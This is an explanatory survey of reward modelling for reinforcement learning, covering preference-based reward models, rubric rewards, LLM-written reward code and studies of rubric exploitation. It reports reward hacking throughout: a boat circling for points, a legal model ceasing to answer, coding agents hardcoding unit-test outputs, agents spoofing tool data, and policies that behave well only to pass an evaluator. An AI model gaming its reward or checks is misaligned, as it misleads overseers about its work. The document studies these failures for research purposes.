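# Open research directions in reward modelling for reinforcement learning

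## What a reward model does, and which of its problems surveys list as open

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the policy, produces an action or an answer and receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Systems trained this way include AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go; InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for chat assistants; and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers.

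A reward model is a learned model, usually a neural network, that scores a policy's outputs when nobody can write the score as a formula. It stands in for the people who set the task, because they cannot grade every output that training requires. It only approximates their judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to produce outputs for which the approximation is poor. Most open problems in reward modelling concern improving the approximation or limiting the damage where it fails.

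### The training loop

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the loop out in its standard form. At each step t the policy π observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function R returns a number. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

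*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that, for a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete, so the sum of rewards is a single score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. In each round of training, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward function scores them. These scores are the only way the designer's intent enters the loop. The algorithm then makes the tokens of higher-scoring answers more probable and those of lower-scoring answers less probable, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

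The environment fixes the states, the actions and their consequences, but the designer has to supply the reward. Sometimes a formula is enough, as in the "walker" task, a standard test in which a simulated body learns to walk. Its reward adds points for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts points for effort, all of which the simulator measures directly. But no instrument measures whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, clear and kind. Such outputs vary along many dimensions that matter to people. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), reward models handle this by inferring an overall notion of "goodness" from people's choices.

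A designer can also learn a reward from demonstrations instead of choices, by looking for one that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. This problem has no unique answer, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. For language models, it is also tedious for people to write an example answer to every request. Comparing two existing answers is much easier, so comparisons have become the usual starting point.

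### Learning a reward from comparisons

The data consist of preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. To turn labels into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

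L = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores together much harder than it would have pushed them apart if the annotator had chosen A. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose.

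The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% and the same loss, so a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The pairs also never compare answers to different prompts, so a score of 2 on one prompt may not indicate the same quality as a 2 on another. This matters when someone uses the score as an absolute grade, for example to reject any answer below a threshold.

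The assumption about how people choose may also be wrong. In tasks with many steps, the model makes the probability of a choice depend on the total reward each sequence of actions collected. Yu and colleagues report an alternative in which people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. Its proposers found that it may predict real preferences better. Other variants give more weight to critical moments, or use labels such as "slightly better" and rankings of several answers at once.

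### Optimising against the learned reward

Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. The danger is that the policy moves to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens, and the training data contains almost none of them. Pan and colleagues point out that as the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate further from this data.

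The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. In effect, the penalty subtracts β times that logarithm from each answer's score. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3.

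The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers were equally likely at the start and again have scores of 2 and 1, the optimal policy favours the first by 73% to 27% at β = 1, and by about 22,000 to one at β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes a one-point difference in score matter a great deal. The penalty doesn't correct wrong scores. It only limits how far the policy can move to raise its score, so over-optimisation (training past the point where true quality stops rising) can still occur.

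Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse. It treats β · ln(π / π₀) as the reward, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This removes the need for a separate reward model and takes less compute, but Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that such implicit rewards are generally worse at scoring answers than explicit reward models.

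An update algorithm also needs to know whether a score is good for that particular prompt. A reward of 0.8 is excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the reward the policy can expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, does without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

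advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

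If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, the reward does not distinguish between them and the prompt contributes no signal from it. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is harmless when the reward records whether an answer is right, because any difference is real, but when the reward comes from a learned model, a gap of 0.01 may be noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in image generation, where the normalisation magnifies negligible score differences and the policy fits itself to them.

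### The forms a reward can take

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number for an answer. A generative reward model writes a rationale before it gives a verdict. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a task as well as, or instead of, its outcome. A rubric is a weighted list of written criteria for one task. An AI judge, which is a language model acting as grader, marks each criterion as met or not met. An automatic check is a program that decides whether an output is correct, such as a unit test for code. A reward built on an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

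These forms overlap and can be combined. For example, a generative reward model can grade steps, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) merges rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks into one reward. Choosing among the forms largely means choosing what the reward will depend on. Rubrics extend training to tasks without a single right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make the reward depend strongly on the judge's quality.

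The score that the policy trains on is a proxy reward, whatever its form. To check whether training helped, researchers also need a reference reward, a better score that is withheld from training and stands in for what people really want. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" for any answer as its true value minus its proxy reward. In their account, reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy towards answers with a high proxy reward and a falling true value. They argue that this happens because every proxy compresses a rich objective into something simpler, so that very different answers receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks, and the fabricated one may be easier to produce.

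### What the surveys list as open

Lists of open problems in reward modelling go back at least to 2018, when Jan Leike and colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for learning rewards from users and then optimising them. In 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, separated problems that better practice might solve from those that require a different approach.

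More recent surveys have shorter lists. Yu and colleagues name four directions: vector rewards, interpretable reward models, ethical constraints, and "reward foundation models". Zhong and colleagues name three: combining rule-based with learned rewards, rewards for long agent tasks, and rewards for images, audio and video. They also ask whether rule-based reward is enough on its own, among other open questions. The surveys of 2026 put more weight on evaluation and on policies that work against their evaluators. All these lists are expert opinion about where effort should go, not findings, and they rarely include criteria for considering a problem solved. Yu and colleagues give each of their directions a sentence or so. Pan and colleagues ended their literature search in April 2025, so their survey covers little later work. The lists are most useful when each problem is matched to the stage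 of the work where it arises.

**Stating the objective.** A vector reward keeps separate scores for separate aims, such as accuracy and harmlessness, and balances them during training. Drawing on the study of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly propose replacing single scores with structured feedback, because a policy can raise a single score by being longer or more agreeable. Both proposals still require someone to decide how much each aim is worth relative to the others, since the policy update has to trade them off. This is harder for the ethical constraints that Yu and colleagues list, because someone must first turn a principle into a quantity. Pan and colleagues add tasks such as clinical decision support and legal analysis, where the evidence is incomplete and the clear supervision available in a mathematics competition is missing.

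Zhong and colleagues ask how to prevent reward hacking once language models surpass the best human experts. They tentatively suggest using broader reward signals than expert feedback alone, and studying whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. For images, audio and video, the more immediate obstacle is cost, because preference data are more expensive to collect than for text.

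**Training the reward model.** A reward foundation model would be a single general model that gives usable scores to very different inputs, including limb movements. Interpretability also belongs at this stage, because the model's design determines whether people can see why an answer got its score. Zhong and colleagues also ask whether a mixture of specialised experts would work better than the plain Bradley–Terry model, though the two are not strict alternatives, since a mixture of experts is an architecture and Bradley–Terry is an assumption about choices. Robotics has developed its own literature. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites at least five papers from 2026 alone on scoring or checking robot world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions.

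Pairwise tests show which of two answers a reward model ranks higher. Pan and colleagues also want absolute assessment, with evaluators that can find an omission or an invalid step in a single piece of reasoning. For reward functions that a language model writes as code, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests automated checks of the code's structure and a search for counterexamples before deployment. It also recommends reporting three results separately, since a good result on one does not imply a good result on another: whether a reward preserves the intended optimum, whether training stays stable while the reward changes, and whether the source of the reward remains accurate in the situations the new policy creates.

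In 2025, Zhong and colleagues described a growing trend of combining reward models with automatic checks, using checks for mathematics and code and learned rewards for creative tasks. They are unsure whether checks suffice alone. Checks help against reward hacking, but they may give almost no positive signal to a policy that rarely succeeds, and many tasks have no ground truth to check. The 2026 surveys differ on how safe checks are. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of hacking as low because verifiable signals are hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues argue that such signals are too narrow. They reward a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation, and coding agents have hardcoded the outputs that unit tests expect. The second view seems closer to the evidence. Even Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a final-answer reward reinforces flawed reasoning when it leads to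 the right answer.

**Rewarding long tasks.** An agent that browses the web or edits software may take many actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Zhong and colleagues see the challenge as rewarding it consistently along the way so that it keeps improving. Wang and colleagues worry more that the agent may interfere with the measurement itself, for instance by spoofing the data a tool returns. They call for test environments in which the agent's actions cannot alter the reward signal.

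**Optimising against the reward model.** A policy can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore propose updating the reward model with new data during training, or training the policy and reward model against each other. They also warn that the policy and its evaluator may come to share blind spots, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that updating the reward changes the objective during training. The most speculative item on any of the surveys' lists is monitoring a policy's internal activity for signs that it is modelling its evaluator and behaving well only to pass. Testing outputs alone would miss this, because a deceptive policy would give the same answers as an honest one.

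## Writing an objective that can be scored

Before training can start, someone has to turn an aim such as "land the spacecraft safely" into a calculation that returns a number. This takes two decisions: which measurable quantities stand for the aim, and how much each of them counts. In most control tasks the result is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r measures one thing, such as distance from the landing pad, and each w is a weight. Choosing what to measure can be hard even when the aim is obvious. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of rewards built with the help of large pretrained models, gives the example of "keep the object stable". A program could measure stability as change in orientation, contact force, motion on camera or some combination, and each choice would train a somewhat different behaviour.

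The work of writing an objective rarely carries over from one task to the next. Reward weights for landing a spacecraft don't help with grasping a cup, and few of the criteria for a good answer about chest pain apply to an answer about tenancy law. A robotics laboratory may need a few dozen objectives, but a developer training a general assistant may need a way to score responses to many thousands of different prompts.

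### Reward functions written by hand

Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function, trains a policy on it, watches what the policy does and adjusts the weights. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight driving publications whose authors described their reward design process had relied on manual tuning.

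Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how much work this takes. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked and the total reward each clip received under their current weights. Six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Ignoring ties, this score is the number of pairs the reward orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total. A reward that orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly gets (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.6.

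Policies trained on the rewards of these six people landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points. Participants did almost as much work with the agreement score, revising their weights 44 times on average compared with 50 times without it, for a single task whose eight features the researchers had already chosen. Checking a reward against an expert's choices requires no training run, but it can only expose errors in behaviour that the clips show.

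### What a missing term does

The best-known example of an omission is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained with these points as the reward, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

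DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a payment along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. There is a safe form of shaping, which pays only for changes in a "potential" Φ, an estimate of how far along the task is:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If Φ is distance along the course, a boat that circles back to where it started earns no net bonus, because the losses on the way back cancel the gains on the way out. Bonuses of this form provably leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. The designer still has to state the original task correctly and find a useful Φ.

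Language models produce the same kind of failure. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a reward built only from surface features:

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The reward measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three. It did not depend on whether the response gave an answer. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Average response length rose from 107 words to 193.

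Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that not answering is the best response to such a reward. They assume that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text whether or not it states an answer. Then a policy that never answers has at least as high an expected reward as any policy with the same surface features, and a strictly higher one than a policy that sometimes gives short answers. This is because the reward ignores the answer line, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score, while a bare "Answer: Yes" has no citations and almost no length.

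The proposition shows only that an essay gets the same reward whether or not it ends in an answer. In the experiment, a length limit probably made answers rarer. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its answer last, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or the limit cut its answers off. They ran the training only once, and the trained model gave too few answers (about 35) to show whether it kept its legal ability.

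They propose three repairs. One is to reward only citations that appear in a case-law database, which removes the reward for inventing cases but still gives none for answering. The other two make the reward depend on the answer, and both require someone to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with none. A correctness term gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right in 55.6% of the cases it answered, so answering would have added an average of only 0.556 − 0.444, or about 0.11, times the term's weight to its reward. A format penalty subtracts points for a missing answer. This needs no answer key, but it would also punish a model that declines to answer because the facts are insufficient.

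### Reward code written by a language model

Since 2023, researchers have automated much of the trial and error in reward design. Ma and colleagues established the loop that most later systems follow. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes several candidate reward functions as programs. The system trains a policy on each candidate, inspects the results and asks the language model to revise the best one.

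*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems and follows one round on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps, so five such rounds train 40 policies. The best policy succeeded in 89% of tests and the worst in none. The system kept the best reward and showed the language model how each component of that reward, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The language model used this record to write the next version.

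Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But it tried 16 candidates in each of five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task. The 2026 review of reward design warns against leaving this search out when counting how much training a method used. If a system tests 20 candidates for 10,000 steps each and then trains the final policy for 100,000, it has used 300,000 steps. A fair comparison would also count the failed attempts behind the hand-written reward.

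A method called CARD reduces the training needed to screen rewards by discarding, without training on it, any reward that fails to score stored successes above stored failures. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps of the methods it was compared with and performed worse, though by less than that difference might suggest. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a generator that writes the reward in a single pass, drawing on earlier experiments with changing rewards.

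Running without errors is weak evidence that reward code is correct. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* separates evidence that the code parses, that it runs safely, that its score rises with real progress, that a policy trained on it behaves as intended, and that the code has a provable property, such as a fixed upper bound on its score. The most dangerous errors occur in code that passes the first two tests but rewards the wrong quantity.

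Ma and colleagues print an example of how easily this happens. The reward is for turning an object in a robot hand, and one revision adds a penalty for spinning it too fast. The penalty applies above a speed of 0.5, but its formula is e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as speed rises. It falls from about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to below 0.01 at 1.5, so very fast spinning is barely penalized.

The loop also needs a way to tell which policy is best. Many systems, including Eureka, use a success measure that comes with the simulator, so someone has already written part of the objective. *RDA* (2026) replaces this measure with a model that evaluates video of the trained policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that on simulated humanoid tasks, agreement with the instructions was 0.70 with this method and 0.47 with a version of Eureka that received only reward statistics. GPT-4.1,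 another AI model, graded the agreement.

Video can hide important parts of a policy's behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated how fully policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks but only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned over 75% of the simulator's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward. The study had only two raters, but telling hopping backwards from walking does not require a large panel.

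### General written principles

A developer can also write a single set of principles for all tasks and have an AI judge apply them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known example. A language model uses a short list of principles to criticise and revise answers, and then to choose between pairs of them. Those choices train a reward model.

Using one document of principles for every prompt is by far the cheapest option per task, but it leaves out nearly everything specific. A principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" doesn't specify which dose of a medicine is correct, or whether a frightened patient needs the full list of side effects. The judge decides these details based on its own training, and a different judge may decide them differently. Developers can compare a sample of the judge's choices with people's, but agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement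 on an unusual prompt. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, describes a shift from criteria for a whole dataset or field towards criteria for each prompt.

### A rubric for each prompt

With a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the AI judge marks as met (s = 1 for a criterion met, 0 for one missed):

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The critical criterion, with weight 5, is that the answer tells them to call an ambulance. Five minor criteria, with weight 1 each, cover matters such as likely causes and plain language. An answer that meets all five minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. An answer that says only "call an ambulance" also scores 0.5, so training treats the two as equally good.

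Many methods give every criterion the same weight because they have no data for setting weights. In this example, equal weights would give the dangerous answer 0.83 and the safe one 0.17. Raising the critical criterion's weight to 15 ranks the safe answer higher, at 0.75 to 0.25, but the dangerous answer still gets some reward. A veto fixes this by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails the critical criterion. Some methods go further and give a reward only when an answer meets every criterion. An answer that meets five of the six criteria then gets the same reward as one that meets none, so a policy that rarely meets all six has little to learn from.

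Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The survey cites an experiment in which this worked better than the formula. However, a single score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria, so the scoring is harder to inspect.

Experts write the best rubrics, but slowly. At 15 minutes each, rubrics for 10,000 prompts would take 2,500 hours. With ten criteria per rubric and eight sampled answers per prompt, one pass through those prompts also requires 800,000 separate judgements. Language models can write rubrics much faster, and they do better when given an expert's guidelines or retrieved facts. A common technique is to show the model two answers and ask what makes one better. This produces criteria that separate good answers from bad, but it can easily miss a fault that both answers share.

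Filtering can remove vague or unreliable criteria, but it does not add missing ones. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* also points out that a fixed rubric can become incomplete during training, as the policy makes new kinds of mistakes or learns to exploit the wording. Some systems rewrite their rubrics based on the policy's latest answers, but this takes more computation and makes the objective less stable.

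### Stating criteria or learning their weights

People can often list what matters to them more easily than they can say how much each item matters. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both a stated rubric and a reward learned from choices for agents that have to repair damage they have caused on a computer, such as posting confidential data in a public channel. From 40 written comparisons of recovery plans, they derived eight criteria: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of side harms, communication and respect for the user's autonomy. Participants then rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the plan they preferred, making 1,130 choices in total.

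For each test task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans. In one version, GPT-4.1 picked a plan using the eight criteria as an unweighted rubric. In the other, a small reward model trained on the human choices picked the plan. People then compared recordings of the agents on 50 tasks. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the rubric version scored 75 points above the unaided agent, which implies that people would prefer it 61% of the time. The reward-model version scored 120 points above the unaided agent, which implies a preference rate of 67%.

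The human choices also show why weights are hard to state in advance. Other ratings being equal, one extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds that people would choose a plan by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for comprehensiveness. Few people writing a rubric would have given comprehensiveness a negative weight. The other five criteria had no clear overall effect, although some mattered more in particular settings, such as autonomy in mental-health scenarios.

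None of this establishes that learned weights are better. The difference between the two versions lies within the confidence intervals, and an AI judge that compared them favoured the rubric. The versions also differed in their models, not just their weights. Pairs of annotators who judged the same plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the learned reward describes an average that may suit few individuals. A cleaner test would keep the same judge and the same eight criteria and vary only the weights, which could be equal, set by experts, or fitted to choices.

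The two approaches can also be combined. In a method called R*, a language model proposes the terms of a reward, and comparisons between behaviours are used to set its numerical parameters. Muslimani and colleagues likewise turned to learning rewards from preferences after seeing how much work manual tuning took. Fitting weights cannot restore a criterion that nobody listed. A reward model that takes the whole plan as input might capture the missing criterion, but then nobody can inspect the reward to see what it contains.

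### Scaling specifications and knowing when one is complete

Nobody has shown how to produce sound specifications for many tasks without an expert reviewing each one. Language models have made specifications easy to write, but checking them has not become as easy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human inspection revealed that some camera views hid the outcome the AI judge was scoring. Reward search also starts over with each new task. Reusing rewards would probably require writing them in terms of general relations, such as one object being inside another, instead of one simulator's variable names.

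A convincing test would be to generate specifications for several hundred varied tasks and have experts review only a random sample. Policies would be trained on all the specifications, and people who had not seen them would judge the resulting behaviour. It would be progress if serious omissions were no more common in the unreviewed specifications than in expert-written ones.

Knowing that a specification is complete is harder, and there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can guarantee. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If policies can mix their actions in any proportions, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives a policy nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies. Anyone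 who claims that a specification is complete therefore needs to state which behaviours the claim covers.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest accepting that specifications will be incomplete. Their system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, it accounts for the different aims that fit this evidence and acts cautiously. This reduced harmful side effects in their experiments. The method does not identify the term missing from the reward, and it depends on knowing which situations the designer considered.

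## How policies exploit rubrics, and what reduces it

A policy trained on a rubric reward can exploit faults in the written criteria or in the AI judge that applies them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of fault by training the same model under a weak judge and a strong one, then having three frontier models mark the answers again.

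The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a reference panel that was not used in training. On answers from the policy before this training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge matched it on 92% of both.

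### The exploitation rate

A training judge's score can rise because answers improve or because the policy learns what the judge wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and listed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

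If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject does not count, so the measure is conservative.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

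The policy trained under the weak judge improved at first. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising.

The panel is an imperfect reference. Its members and the strong training judge all scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement (macro-F1) with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. Some of the exploitation recorded under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

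Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 of these conversations, where the untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, which does not match the scores it lists.) The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

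### How judges misapply criteria

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each, and sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them, for example two symptoms where the rubric asks for three.
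- **Treating the implicit as explicit (35%).** The judge infers a statement that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related concept, or a passage on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Better judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

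*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. It took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete whatever met the criterion, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When the edit instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93% and 95%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 points lower when the required content was removed than when generic statements were removed.

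Such mistakes can reverse the direction of training, because GRPO compares the answers in a group with each other. Suppose a rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. Answer A asks and scores 0.6. Answer B does not ask, but the judge credits it anyway, and it scores 0.7. If these two answers form the group, training makes B more likely and A less likely. Without the mistaken credit, B would score 0.5 and training would favour A.

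### What the rubrics leave out

A better judge cannot reward a quality that the rubric omits. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it did not see the rubric.

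On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy higher for completeness (5.6, up from 4.6). They rated it lower for factual correctness (4.0, down from 4.9), relevance (4.8, down from 5.9) and conciseness (2.8, down from 5.7). The overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

One possible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was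 almost unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met.

These are correlations, and the gap is probably wider because the rubric-free judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to mark down long answers containing several errors. Even so, overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

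### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It relies on a model meeting far more of a rubric when it can see the rubric. The judges gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Training should teach the policy to write the better answers without seeing the rubric.

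At each checkpoint, the researchers add the rubric to the prompt and sample ten answers for each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the policy gives each answer with and without the rubric in the prompt:

Δ = average of [ ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric) ]

If an answer's log-probability averages −1.3 per token without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap Δ is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric no longer changes what the policy writes. −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with the rubric and its answers without it.

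In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but the training judge's score rose almost to the end and so didn't show the problem. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the training judge's highest score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points, so the benefit of using the gap was consistent but small.

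The gap cannot detect omissions, because its target answers are also written to fit the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, even though judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

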